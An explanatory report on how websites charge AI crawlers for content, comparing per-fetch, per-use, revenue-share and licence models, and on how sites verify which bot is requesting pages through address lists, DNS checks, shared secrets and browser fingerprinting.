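# Charging AI crawlers for web content and verifying which bot is asking

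## How AI crawlers read websites and why sites want payment

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s to build their indexes. AI companies now run them too, both to gather text for training models and to look up pages when someone asks a chatbot a question. Crawlers customarily pay nothing for the pages they fetch, but since July 2025 several firms have built systems that let websites charge them. The best known comes from Cloudflare, a content delivery network (CDN). A CDN's servers sit between a site and its visitors, so they can block a request or charge for it. More than a fifth of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, the company's own July 2026 market review by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear.

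### One request, from the bot to the site and back

Suppose a bot called ExampleBot wants an article from a newspaper's site. If it follows the rules, it first fetches robots.txt, a small file that every site keeps in the same place and that lists the paths each bot may fetch. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, specifies how a bot should read the file. The bot looks for the group of rules under its own name and, if there is none, obeys the group under an asterisk, which covers all other bots. If two rules match the same address, the bot follows the longer one, so a site can close a directory and still leave one page in it open. The bot should not rely on its copy of the file for more than a day.

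Then it requests the article. The request is a few lines of text containing the page's address and some headers, one of which is the User-Agent string. For this bot the string might read "Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; ExampleBot/0.1)", usually with a link to a page about the bot. The bot's operator, the company or person who runs it, chooses this text. *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for web requests, discourages programs from using one another's names but provides no way to check the name given.

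If the site uses a CDN, the request arrives there first. The CDN checks the request against the site's settings, then returns a stored copy of the page, passes the request to the site's own server (the origin), or blocks it. These settings are separate from robots.txt and can contradict it. OpenAI tells advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot open to check robots.txt first, then any bot protection from Cloudflare, Akamai or a similar company.

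The server's reply opens with a three-digit code. A 200 means success, and the page follows. A 403 means the server understood the request and refuses it. A 402 means "Payment Required". The IETF still lists 402 as reserved for future use, but payment systems now send it along with a price, which a bot can accept and then repeat the request.

Sites often refuse or fail to serve crawler requests. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) reports that 38.9 percent of crawler requests that month ended in an HTTP status code between 400 and 499, up from 33.1 percent in January. Sites served 45.8 percent. SEOmator, which sells search-optimisation software, compiled the report from Cloudflare's public traffic statistics. Because the 400s include "page not found", the 38.9 percent figure overstates how often sites turn crawlers away on purpose.

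### What robots.txt leaves out

Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, and it became a formal standard in 2022. According to the standard, "These rules are not a form of access authorization," so a bot that ignores the file still gets the page unless something else stops it.

robots.txt is also limited in what it can express, since a site can only allow or disallow access by bot name and path. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, a proposal for a successor, points out that a site cannot use robots.txt to state a price or a licence, to permit indexing while forbidding training by the same bot, or to verify that a client calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot.

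A site that starts charging crawlers also has to keep robots.txt free. If a request for that file returns any code from 400 to 499, the standard lets the crawler treat the site as having no rules. A site that responds with 402 or 403 to everything a bot requests, including robots.txt, can still block the bot, but it can no longer complain that the bot broke a rule.

Most sites have no AI rules. According to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, about 13 percent of 668,523 sites sampled in September 2026 had them. Sites with rules differ on which crawlers they allow. In a Cloudflare scan of 4,367 robots.txt files from leading sites on 26 October 2026, reported by SEOmator, 639 disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot and 363 expressly allowed it.

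### Three reasons to fetch a page

*Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) sorts AI fetches by purpose into training, search and agent. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, both run a separate bot for each purpose.

| Purpose | What happens to the page | OpenAI's bot | Anthropic's bot | What the site may get back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Its text helps to build or tune a model | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | No visitors, by design |
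| Search index | The company stores it to answer later queries | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | Links, and some visitors |
| Live answer or task (agent) | The bot reads it at once, often with a person waiting | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | A citation, sometimes a click |

The purpose of a fetch matters to a site that sells access. After a training fetch, the model keeps what it learned and the site gets nothing further. A search fetch resembles the old arrangement with search engines, and many sites want it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* quotes the company's warning that sites blocking either of Anthropic's non-training bots may become less visible in users' searches. An agent's fetch is harder to classify because it serves a real reader who may never see the page or its advertisements.

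Operators also treat the third kind differently. In December 2025, OpenAI edited its crawler documentation to remove wording that said ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

Companies do not separate their bots by purpose as cleanly as the table suggests. OpenAI lets a site admit OAI-SearchBot and refuse GPTBot, but if a site admits both, the company may use a single crawl for both purposes, so counting fetches by bot name can miss some uses. Some companies do not separate their bots at all. Lee and Becker name Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot as mixed-purpose crawlers, which fetch pages for both ordinary search and AI. A site can opt out of Google's AI training by disallowing Google-Extended in robots.txt, but no bot fetches pages under that name, so a CDN cannot use it to block or charge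 a crawler. Blocking Googlebot itself is impractical for most sites because Google supplies about 88 percent of referrals by Weiss and colleagues' count.

The share of crawling done for training depends on which bots are counted. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) reports that training made up 79 percent of crawling by AI-only bots in July 2025, up from 72 percent a year earlier, while search fell from 26 to 17 percent. Cloudflare's 2026 figures add a category for mixed-purpose crawlers, which lowers every other share, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Within the 2026 series, SEOmator reports training at 43.9 percent in January, 50.7 percent at a July peak and 43.8 percent in October, when mixed-purpose crawling made up another 39.2 percent. Training is still the largest declared purpose, but this year's growth has been in search crawling, which can lead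 to a link and rose from 2.6 to 11.6 percent over the same ten months.

### Pages for visitors

For most of the web's history, sites let search engines copy their pages in return for traffic, which they could turn into advertising income or subscriptions. In Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025), chief executive Matthew Prince says Google built the web's business model on this deal and argues that AI has broken the deal. Cloudflare used the occasion to start blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites.

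Cloudflare's main evidence is the crawl-to-refer ratio, which Belson and Rhea explain in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*. It is the number of requests for HTML pages made by a company's bots, for any purpose, divided by the number of page requests from people who clicked a link on that company's service. Cloudflare recognises those clicks by the Referer header (the official spelling), in which a browser may name the page the reader came from. A ratio of 500 means the bots fetched 500 pages for each visitor the company's service sent.

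The 2025 columns below come from Cloudflare and the 2026 columns from SEOmator, which drew them from the same Cloudflare service, Radar.

| Company | Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,066 | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 195 | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

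The early Anthropic figures that people still quote are badly out of date. Claude gained web search with clickable sources in the spring of 2025 and began sending visitors to websites. By October 2026, Anthropic's ratio of pages crawled to visitors sent had fallen almost six-hundredfold. The ratio for Perplexity, an AI search company, rose because its crawling grew faster than its referrals. Its bot's share of AI-bot requests increased from 0.18 percent in June 2026 to 2.57 percent in October. Mistral, a French AI company, sent ten visitors for every page it crawled in one week of June 2025, but Radar counted no visitors from it from August to October 2026.

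Some of this movement comes from how the ratios are measured. TechnologyChecker's *Search engine market share* lists 1,083 pages per visitor for Perplexity in the third quarter of 2026, while the monthly series lists 2,372 for September alone. Both are correct for the periods they cover. Radar also lowered every ratio by exactly 1 in the autumn of 2026. That reduction is negligible for Anthropic but amounts to a fifth of Google's figure, so Google's apparent improvement since July 2025 may be partly due to the change in calculation.

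The visitor count is the less reliable part of the ratio. Belson and Rhea acknowledge that clicks from Claude's app carry no Referer header and that other apps probably behave the same way, so the ratios may be too high by an unknown amount. The error can be large, as in OpenAI's October figure. ChatGPT also adds a tag to the links it shows, which let SEOmator compare the two signals on its own site. In the week of 13 September, 149 of 274 tagged visits carried the header, but in the week of 18 October only 3 of 601 did. ChatGPT was sending the site more visitors, but Cloudflare, which relies on the header, could identify almost none of them as referrals. Data from one site can't establish how widespread the change was, but Radar's weekly ratio for OpenAI jumped at the same time, from 361 to 1,995.

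PPC Land's *Crawl-to-referral ratio* objects in principle that a training crawler cannot refer anyone to a site, so a high ratio partly reflects how much a company trains. Chowdhury notes that the company that publishes the ratio also sells the remedy for the imbalance it measures.

Even allowing for these objections, the imbalance is real, though smaller than the headlines suggested. In October 2026 ClaudeBot made 11.8 percent of all crawler requests on Cloudflare's network, half as many as Googlebot. Claude's website supplied 0.40 percent of referrals, while Google supplied 91 percent. ChatGPT's share peaked at 0.90 percent in July, before its links stopped carrying the referrer header. Even if the AI companies' true shares were several times higher, they would still send sites far fewer visitors than search engines do for a comparable amount of crawling.

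### Fewer clicks from Google itself

Google's ratio of pages crawled to visitors sent was high only in spring 2025, so it is weak evidence against the company. Prince said in May 2025 that Google crawled fifteen pages for each visitor it sent, up from two a decade earlier. Radar showed 14.6 in March of that year and 22.5 in April, but the ratio had fallen back to 5.4 by July and hardly moved through 2026, even as Google put AI summaries on more of its results pages.

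A steady ratio does not prove that visitors kept coming, however, because the ratio also stays the same when Google's crawling and referrals fall in the same proportion. Direct counts of referrals are more useful. Among its news customers, Cloudflare found that Google referrals were 9 percent lower in March 2025 than in January, and 15 percent lower in April.

The best evidence on clicks comes from outside the industry, in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Researchers used the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. They reran each of the 68,879 different Google searches these people made in March 2025 the following month to see whether an AI summary appeared, and checked which page the person had opened next. About 18 percent of the searches produced a summary. People clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent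 of visits with a summary and 15 percent of visits without one. They clicked a source inside the summary in 1 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session in 26 percent of visits with a summary and 16 percent of visits without one.

The study was observational, and two things could distort the gap. Google does not always show a summary for the same search, so the April re-run must have put some searches in the wrong group, which would tend to shrink the gap. Summaries also appeared for 53 percent of searches of ten words or more but only 8 percent of one- or two-word searches, and people who type out a full question may be less likely to click anyway, which would tend to widen it. Publishers therefore cannot use the study to work out how many readers they lost to summaries, but it does support the complaint that a page can contribute to an answer on Google and get almost no visits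 from it.

Sites also bear the cost of serving crawlers' requests. AI bots made 6.3 percent of the requests that Cloudflare classified in October 2026, and mixed-purpose crawlers made another 4.0 percent. Conroy reports in *Making AI search smarter* that more than half of the crawling by bots Cloudflare considers well-behaved is wasted on pages that have not changed since the last visit. The load can be heavy for a small site. PatronView, a database for researching donors, recorded about 117,000 requests a day from Amazon's crawler, according to PPC Land.

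A site that wants to charge AI crawlers for its pages has two problems. A crawler's operator may go without a page, or get it another way, rather than pay. The site also needs more than the name on a request to identify whose bot sent it, because anyone can use any name.

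## Deciding what to charge for

A site that wants to charge AI companies must first decide what to charge for, and that choice largely determines who counts usage. The site can charge when a bot fetches a page or when the page later appears in an answer. It can also sell general permission to use its content, or charge for work it does at an agent's request.

Prebid, which makes widely used open-source software for advertising auctions, published a guide to the options in November 2026. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) lists the guide's four models as pay per access, pay per use, revenue share and direct deal. A direct deal is a contract that can set its price using any of the other three models, so the table below replaces it with a licence for stated purposes. The last row, work for an agent, is not one of the guide's models.

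| What the site sells | What triggers payment | Who counts | Can the site check? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fetch | A bot requests a page and receives it | The site or its CDN | Yes, in the request logs | The bot keeps a copy and pays once |
| A use in an answer | The page appears in, or supports, an AI answer | The AI company | Only by sampling | The company misses uses, or defines them narrowly |
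| A share of revenue | The AI product earns money | The AI company | Not without a right to audit | The site sees neither the total nor how the company divides it |
| A licence for stated purposes | The parties sign or renew | Nobody needs to | It can check the payment but not the conduct | The buyer uses the pages for something else |
| A change or an action | The site finishes the work | Both sides must agree that it is finished | It can check its own work, not always the result | The sides dispute completion, or the buyer gains influence over content |

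### Charging by the fetch

Charging by the fetch is the easiest model to audit. A publisher can match each charge to a request in its own logs and needs no report from the buyer, which the Prebid guide counts as an advantage. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl lets site owners charge "a fee every time an AI crawler accesses a page", according to the company's *What is Pay Per Crawl?*. Cloudflare is the merchant of record, meaning it is the legal seller, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site. It records a charge when a crawler identifies itself, signals that it will pay and receives the page, according to PPC Land's *cloudflare launches pay per crawl to monetize ai content access*.

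That holds only if the site checks the right logs. When a CDN serves a stored copy, the request never reaches the origin server and doesn't appear in its log. The site then has to rely on the records of the CDN, which also does the billing. This is less worrying than relying on the buyer, since Cloudflare keeps an unpublished share of each sale and would lose money by undercounting.

The guide's main objection to charging per fetch is that the price doesn't depend on how the AI company uses the page. A company that stores a copy pays once, even if it uses that copy for thousands of answers. A fee also gives AI companies a reason to fetch less, and repeat visits to unchanged pages are the easiest to cut. A site that multiplies its current crawler traffic by a price will therefore probably overestimate its income.

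Cloudflare is itself helping crawlers to skip those visits. In July 2026 it began a research programme that tells AI search companies which pages have changed. Conroy explains that it combines Cloudflare's own view of human and bot traffic with signals that site owners choose to share. The programme covers search only, and Cloudflare passes on no page content. In *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*, Southern (2026) reports the chief executive as saying that OpenAI was paying for such hints by November. When a hint lets a crawler skip a fetch, the site's server has less work to do, but a site that charges by the fetch also loses a sale.

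Charging per fetch suits training better than search. Once a model has learned from a page, it does not open the page again to answer a question, and nobody can reliably tell which of its answers draw on that page, so the site cannot charge for each later use. A site selling to a training crawler must therefore choose between a price per fetch and a licence. Cloudflare's experiments with payment by use concern search and agents.

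### The same two pages under both prices

Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because a crawler may fetch one page once for thousands of answers and another page repeatedly for none. Suppose a bot fetches page A once and the AI company uses it in 1,000 answers. The same bot fetches page B 1,000 times and the company never uses it. The site charges $0.001, the lowest price Pay Per Crawl allows, either for each fetch or for each use.

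| | Fetches | Uses | Income if charging per fetch | Income if charging per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 1 | 1,000 | $0.001 | $1.00 |
| Page B | 1,000 | 0 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Both | 1,001 | 1,000 | $1.001 | $1.00 |

A site that owns both pages earns almost the same whichever unit it charges for. If two sites own them, the unit determines which site earns the dollar. The unit also affects what a site writes next, because a price per fetch pays the site for page B even though that page helped nobody.

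The example uses equal prices for simplicity. In general, charging by use earns more than charging by fetch when the number of uses per fetch exceeds the fetch price divided by the use price. If a use sold for half as much as a fetch, the site would need more than two uses per fetch to earn more. Pages A and B together have just under one use per fetch, so at $0.0005 per use they would earn $0.50 instead of $1.001.

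To apply this rule, a site needs to know the number of fetches and the number of uses. It can count fetches in its own logs, but it relies on the AI company to report uses. Suppose the company reports only 600 of page A's 1,000 uses. The site receives $0.60 instead of $1.00, and it can't detect the underreporting from its log, which shows one fetch either way. Now suppose the crawler's operator responds to a price per fetch by fetching page B only once a day, which cuts the month's fetches from 1,000 to 30. Income from B drops from $1.00 to $0.03, but the site can see the drop and its cause in its own records.

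A publisher can partly check an AI company's usage reports by asking the company's product questions that the publisher's pages should answer and counting how often it cites them. This may expose a company that falsely reports no uses, but it cannot confirm a total because the publisher doesn't know how often other people asked the same questions.

### From Pay Per Crawl to Pay Per Use

On 1 July 2026, a year after launching Pay Per Crawl, Cloudflare announced that it was starting to turn the product into Pay Per Use. It said it was making the change because the number of fetches did not reflect value. Conroy adds that an agent may search dozens of times to answer one question, and argues that pricing should now be based on the outcome rather than the crawl or the click. The freshness programme, announced in the same post, fits payment by use much better than payment by fetch, because a site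 paid by use loses no revenue when crawlers fetch its pages less often.

Cloudflare began with two partners, each with a different basis for payment. Ceramic.ai, a search company, brought a "pay-per-query" model. A site opts in through Cloudflare, and Ceramic pays when the site's content appears in its search results. Ceramic also reports to the site the top queries that led to its pages, the page and snippet shown, and the average position in the results. With You.com, an AI search company, an agent buys a specific piece of premium content when it needs it, without a prior commitment. PPC Land noted that Cloudflare disclosed no prices for either arrangement.

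You.com's model is closer to selling single articles than to charging per use. Each payment is for a named item, so a site that delivers the items itself can match payments to deliveries.

Ceramic's model does depend on the buyer's count, and despite the name Pay Per Use, it triggers payment when a page appears in search results, even if the agent never reads the page or uses it in the final answer. If an agent runs twenty searches for one question and a page appears in five of them, the site might be owed five payments, one, or none if the answer relied on other pages. A pay-per-use contract has to specify which. Ceramic's report covers the top queries and gives average positions, which helps a publisher decide what to write but doesn't give an auditor a complete record to total.

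A buyer who pays each time a page appears also has some control over how often that happens. Ceramic ranks the search results and pays for what appears in them, so it would save money by favouring free pages. Nobody has reported that Ceramic does this, but any search company that pays by appearance would have the same incentive, and a site could not easily tell whether its pages were ranked lower for their quality or their cost.

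Pay Per Use entered beta on 30 September 2026. AI companies report when they use publishers' content, and Cloudflare handles the billing, payouts and reporting, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026). The payments therefore cover the uses "that buyers report" (Southern, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*, 2026). Cloudflare can compare a buyer's reports with the crawling it observes, and a company that crawls heavily but reports no uses would stand out. But page B is also crawled heavily and not used, so a report of no uses would be accurate for that page.

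### Revenue shares and Google's AI contribution pilot

In a revenue share, an AI company pays publishers part of what its product earns, divided according to its own measure of each publisher's contribution. A site's payment is the product's revenue, times the portion set aside for publishers, times the site's share of all contributions. The site would need to check all three numbers, but the AI company holds them. Even if the numbers are accurate, a site's income can fall while the AI company uses its pages more, because other sites' contributions have grown faster or the product has earned less.

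Google's AI contribution pilot resembles a revenue share in that Google alone measures the contribution, but Google has not published what share of revenue, if any, it sets aside. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* revealed the size of the pilot in September 2026, when Google had been testing it for less than a year. The pilot pays for contributions to AI Overviews (the summaries above search results), AI Mode (Google's conversational search) and the Gemini chatbot.

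Google pays for a page when the page "contributes significantly" to the creation of a response, according to the Google help document quoted in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026). Google counts only the stage at which web content can influence what the model writes. It pays nothing for afterwards using the page to confirm a fact or adding a link to it.

The sampling check described above does not work under this rule. A publisher that finds its link under an answer cannot conclude that Google owes it anything, because Google may have added the link after the model wrote the text. The publisher also does not know how large a contribution must be to count as significant, or what a qualifying one is worth.

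Participants see very little of the calculation. A publisher that joins gets an extra panel in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes the panel as a monthly earnings figure with some history and no other detail. Some participants told The Information that they had no idea how Google calculated the sums, which rose and fell from month to month without explanation.

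Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced a separate set of figures showing how often a site's pages appeared in generative AI features, by page, country, device and date. Dividing a publisher's earnings by these appearances would not give a very meaningful price per use. The reports cover Search and Discover (Google's feed of suggested articles), while the pilot also pays for answers in Gemini, and an appearance can be a link that does not qualify for payment. Google also supplies both the earnings and the appearance figures.

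The payments vary enormously. According to the passages that Schwartz quotes from The Information:

- one early participant earns more than $1 million a year;
- a publisher that joined a few months before the report had earned about $50,000 to $60,000;
- smaller sites had earned less than $1,000 over several months.

For several small and midsize sites, the payments came to less than 0.1 percent of their own advertising revenue, so a site earning $1 million a year from advertisements would get under $1,000. These figures come from unnamed people familiar with the programme and are too few to show what a typical participant earns.

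Google describes the pilot as an early test of how to reward high-quality content, and a publisher can leave at any time. But leaving is a weak threat, because blocking Googlebot during a dispute over payment would do most sites too much harm. An executive at one participating publisher told The Information that Google appeared to be testing a deal in which it uses the content and decides what it is worth. Critics quoted by Davies and Guaglione call the pilot a legal fig leaf.

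### Selling a licence and stating its terms

A licence removes the need to count fetches or citations, because the buyer pays a fixed sum to use the pages for agreed purposes, such as search and live answers but not training. The site earns nothing extra if use is heavy, and it has to check that the buyer keeps to those purposes.

A site mostly can't verify how a crawler's operator uses its pages. A bot can declare its purpose in each request and sign the declaration, but Chowdhury points out that the signature proves only who made the declaration and that nobody altered it, not that it is true. A signed receipt likewise proves only that the site delivered a page under stated terms, not what happened to the page afterwards. A site can detect some breaches by comparing a company's behaviour with its promises, such as when the company promises to quote briefly but reproduces whole articles,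 or claims to be building a search index but never sends a visitor, but training leaves much less evidence.

Cloudflare's chief executive has suggested that sites may charge agents less when they explain their visits. The explanation could help a site decide what to offer, but any price that depends on purpose gives operators a motive to misstate their agents' purpose. A site should probably keep such discounts small until it has seen how a given operator behaves.

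A site has to state its terms in a form bots can read, whatever it sells. Several groups have proposed ways to state terms that robots.txt cannot express.

The IETF's **AI Preferences** working group is drafting two documents. One defines a vocabulary for preferences about how automated systems may use content, with categories that include AI training and search. The other explains how to attach those preferences to pages, through robots.txt or through headers in the server's reply. A site could use them to permit search and refuse training even when the same bot does both. As of September 2026, the vocabulary was at draft revision 07 and the attachment document at draft revision 05. Neither has a way to state a price, and the group's charter excludes enforcement and authentication.

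**Content signals.** Cloudflare's convention adds lines to robots.txt that state how a bot may use what it fetches. In July 2026 Cloudflare added a setting for the extent of use, which can be "immediate", "reference" or "full". These signals too are preferences, but on its own network Cloudflare can withdraw a bot's Verified status, its mark of recognition for known bots, for abusing them. It does not give that status to bots that reproduce content in full.

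**Really Simple Licensing (RSL)** is an open format for licence terms, launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers. Version 1.0 followed that December. A site writes its terms in a file and points to it from robots.txt. Unlike the two schemes above, RSL can state a price, either for each crawl or for each use in an AI answer. As with robots.txt, a site needs a CDN or its own server to turn away bots that have not accepted the terms.

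**Content monetization protocols.** IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, formed a working group on these protocols in August 2025. They are meant to give publishers and AI companies a common way to arrange access and payment. The unit of payment has been in question here too. According to PPC Land, the group's launch material included an example of a price per crawl, while the organisation's chief executive had argued that summer for payment per query. A shared protocol can make a sale easier between two willing parties, but it does not make an unwilling company buy.

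None of the four stops a bot from taking a page or can reveal whether a buyer trained a model on it. They are still useful because an operator that has received clear terms cannot claim it didn't know them. The terms also need to agree with one another. Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains whose pages went into three large training datasets, and Chowdhury reports that the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service often contradicted each other. Adding a licence file creates a third set of terms that could conflict with the other two.

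### Charging for an action or a change

An agent may want a site to do something as well as provide something to read. Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway, a separate product from Pay Per Crawl, lets a site charge any caller for any resource behind Cloudflare's network. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, by Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, gives examples of what a seller might charge, such as a cent for each POST request to part of a site (a request that sends data to a server, as when someone submits a form) or $0.99 for each support case the seller resolves, "paid only when the work succeeds".

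Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names Ceramic.ai and Stocktwits, a social network for investors, among the first customers, which charge agents for model output, data interfaces and software tools. Delivery is easy to establish in these sales, much as it is with a page, because the seller performs the service by replying to the request.

The support case is harder to sell this way. The gateway uses x402, a protocol that carries the price and the payment inside web requests, and the agent pays before it receives anything. The money goes straight to the seller, and the buyer cannot reverse the charge as they might with a card. Paying first works when the seller delivers at once. If the buyer should pay only when the case is resolved, someone has to hold the money until then, or the seller has to bill afterwards or offer refunds. Lohe and colleagues do not explain who would decide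 whether a case was resolved.

Each job would need a different kind of proof. For a completed booking, the site can give the agent a reference number to look up. For a new data interface, the two sides can agree beforehand on tests and on how long the interface must keep working. Structured data consists of machine-readable labels for facts on a page, such as a price or opening hours. A program can check that the labels are valid and match the text. A factual correction needs the old wording, the new wording and a source good enough to justify the change. Chowdhury's signed receipts would not settle a dispute over any of these, because the site signs them and would be vouching for its own work.

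Accepting payment for corrections raises a further problem. An agent working for a laptop maker might find that a review understates the battery life and offer $5 to have the figure corrected. If the figure is wrong, readers gain from the correction. But the site would then be earning money from companies that ask for changes to its reviews, and a reader or another AI system would see the new figure but not the payment. The site would also have a reason to leave known errors in place until someone paid.

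A site can limit the damage by charging the same fee to review a correction whether it accepts or rejects it, and by publishing who asked and what it changed. Structured data is safer to sell because it restates what the page already contains, but it can still favour whoever pays. If a comparison site labels a paying shop's prices for agents and leaves other shops' prices in plain text, agents may find the paying shop first.

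OpenAI pays for hints that pages have changed, not for the changes themselves. How it structures these payments still matters, because a site that earned a fee for every hint would profit from trivial edits.

Paying publishers by use can influence what they publish, even if nobody pays for a specific change. The Information reported that some publishers in Google's pilot see it as a chance to learn what content is valuable to Google's AI and adapt theirs to match. A site would struggle to label an article whose subject it chose because last month's payment went up, though it can label a correction that someone paid for.

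## Finding out which bot is asking

A site that charges AI crawlers has to know which one is making each request. It can't rely on the User-Agent string, because any program can send one containing "GPTBot".

A site can't separate people from bots by looking for a browser's name, because honest bots include browser names too. The ExampleBot string quoted earlier begins with "Mozilla/5.0", as browsers' strings do. Meunier and Major (2026) explain one reason in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft internet standard. An agent may run on Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, and present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even though its operator wants sites to recognise its traffic.

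DataDome, which sells bot detection, sent requests under the false names of AI bots to about 700,000 popular sites for *The AI Traffic Report* (2026), and most of the sites returned the page. The names may not have fooled them, since a site that admits every visitor would also have returned the page. To isolate the effect of the name, Chen, Chen and Karray requested pages from 4,705 leading sites as Chrome and under fifteen other identities, keeping the address and software the same (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). Of the sites that served Chrome, 21.2 percent refused a request naming ChatGPT-User and 27.8 percent refused one naming ClaudeBot, but only 5.7 percent refused one naming an invented research bot.

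### Impersonation and concealment

A bot can misrepresent itself in two ways. It can impersonate a known bot, as when an unknown scraper calls itself Googlebot, or it can conceal that it is a bot by presenting itself as an ordinary browser.

A site can test a bot's claim to be Google's crawler by checking whether the request came from an address Google uses. This check doesn't work on a bot that poses as a person with a browser, because nobody publishes a list of the addresses people browse from. The site has to look for signs that the visitor is a machine instead.

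| Check | What the site compares | Catches impersonation? | Catches concealment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-Agent string | The name with a list of known bots | No | No |
| Published address list | The request's address with the operator's list | Yes | No |
| Reverse and forward DNS lookup | The address with the operator's domain name | Yes | No |
| Shared secret | A token in the request with one agreed beforehand | Yes | No |
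| Connection, browser and behaviour | The visitor's traits with those of real browsers and people | Sometimes | Sometimes |

A site that correctly identifies a bot may still not know which AI company will use the page. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted unique strings on test websites and used them to match chatbots' answers to the visits that had supplied the text. Claude's answers used text from visits by Bravebot, the crawler of a separate search company. Bravebot gave its own name, so this was neither impersonation nor concealment. Some other chatbots got their text through visits with generic User-Agent strings, which is concealment if the string is a browser's.

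### Checking the address

Every request comes from an IP address, the number to which the site's server sends its reply. A bot that gave a false address would not receive the page, so the address is much better evidence of who is asking than the name the bot gives.

Some operators publish the IP addresses their bots use. Google posts separate machine-readable lists for its search crawlers and for tools that fetch a page at a user's request. Anthropic also publishes a list, and says an address on it indicates that the crawler is Anthropic's. The company advises against blocking these addresses, because a blocked bot can't read robots.txt and may not detect that the site has opted out.

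A site's copy of a list goes out of date when the operator moves its bots. Google (2006) once gave this as a reason for not publishing a list at all. It had moved Googlebot to new addresses a couple of years earlier and struggled to alert site owners who had written the old ones into their settings. It recommended a check through the domain name system (DNS), the directory that links names to addresses, and still documents the method. Suppose a request naming Googlebot arrives from 66.249.66.1:

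1. The site looks up the name registered for that address (a reverse lookup) and gets crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com.
2. It checks that the name ends in a domain Google uses for its bots, in this case googlebot.com.
3. It looks up the address registered for that name (a forward lookup) and gets 66.249.66.1.
4. The two addresses match, so the request came from Google.

The forward lookup matters because whoever controls an address can register any name for it, including one that ends in googlebot.com, but only Google can make a name under googlebot.com point to an address. The site also has to check the end of the name, since googlebot.com.example.net belongs to the owner of example.net.

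A site that admits Googlebot without charge should accept only addresses whose DNS names are under googlebot.com, not any Google domain. Some addresses with names under googleusercontent.com are used by features that other companies run on Google's cloud, such as a news feed reader. Google recommends DNS lookups for occasional checks and its published lists of IP addresses for large volumes of traffic.

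### Bots on rented machines

Address checks suit a company that controls its own addresses, but many bots run on machines rented from cloud companies. According to Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, such a bot loses the reputation it has built up with sites if its operator changes provider or the provider changes its addresses. Several customers may also use the same address, at the same time or in turn, so a site that blocks one of them blocks them all.

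Suppose a scraper rents an IP address from a cloud company in March and overloads a newspaper's site, so the newspaper blocks the address. In April the cloud company assigns the address to a start-up that is willing to pay for articles. The newspaper's server rejects the start-up's bot before it can offer any money, and the start-up doesn't learn why. An operator can avoid sharing addresses by buying its own, but Meunier and Major point out that this is slow and expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and that the addresses may have a bad reputation from earlier owners.

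Rented addresses also make it harder to tell who is behind a request. The cloud company and the bot's operator both list the same address as their own, and little connects the operator's listing to whoever is renting the machine. A site has to match the exact address against the operator's list, because looking up only the network's owner can easily give the wrong answer. TrustMyIP, a small site that offers address checks, counts 18 of the 23 address blocks on Anthropic's list in Google's cloud and three in Microsoft's. A site owner who traces ClaudeBot to Google may conclude that it is a fake and block a real customer. Checking only the owner can also let an impostor through, because ChatGPT-User's requests come from a Microsoft network on which anyone can rent a machine.

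Large sites, or the CDNs in front of them, seem to check more than a bot's name. Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's real fetcher to open 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their own bot, which called itself Claude-User. The real fetcher received 77 percent of the pages and declined to fetch another 14 percent because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out. Sites blocked only 2 percent. The two bots differed in software as well as address, so the test doesn't prove that sites relied on the address, but it suggests that they admit a well-known company's bot and refuse one that uses the same name without proof.

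### Shared secrets

A site and a bot's operator can agree on a secret token, which the bot includes in every request. Nottingham notes that sites already use special headers to recognise services they have hired, such as uptime monitors. A publisher with a direct contract with an AI company could recognise its crawler the same way, even when the crawler changes IP addresses.

The method works for a few partners, but a crawler that visits millions of sites would need a separate secret for each. If it used one secret everywhere, any site could use that secret to impersonate the crawler elsewhere. Replacing a leaked secret also becomes harder as more sites hold it. A bot that signs its requests avoids this problem because it never shares its private key.

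### Looking for signs of a machine

None of these methods catches a bot that identifies itself as Chrome. To catch one, a site can check the list of supported encryption options that a browser sends before requesting a page. The list's contents and order depend on the software, so if they don't match the browser named in the User-Agent string, the visitor is probably a bot. Scripts on the page can collect more evidence, such as the browser's fonts and screen size.

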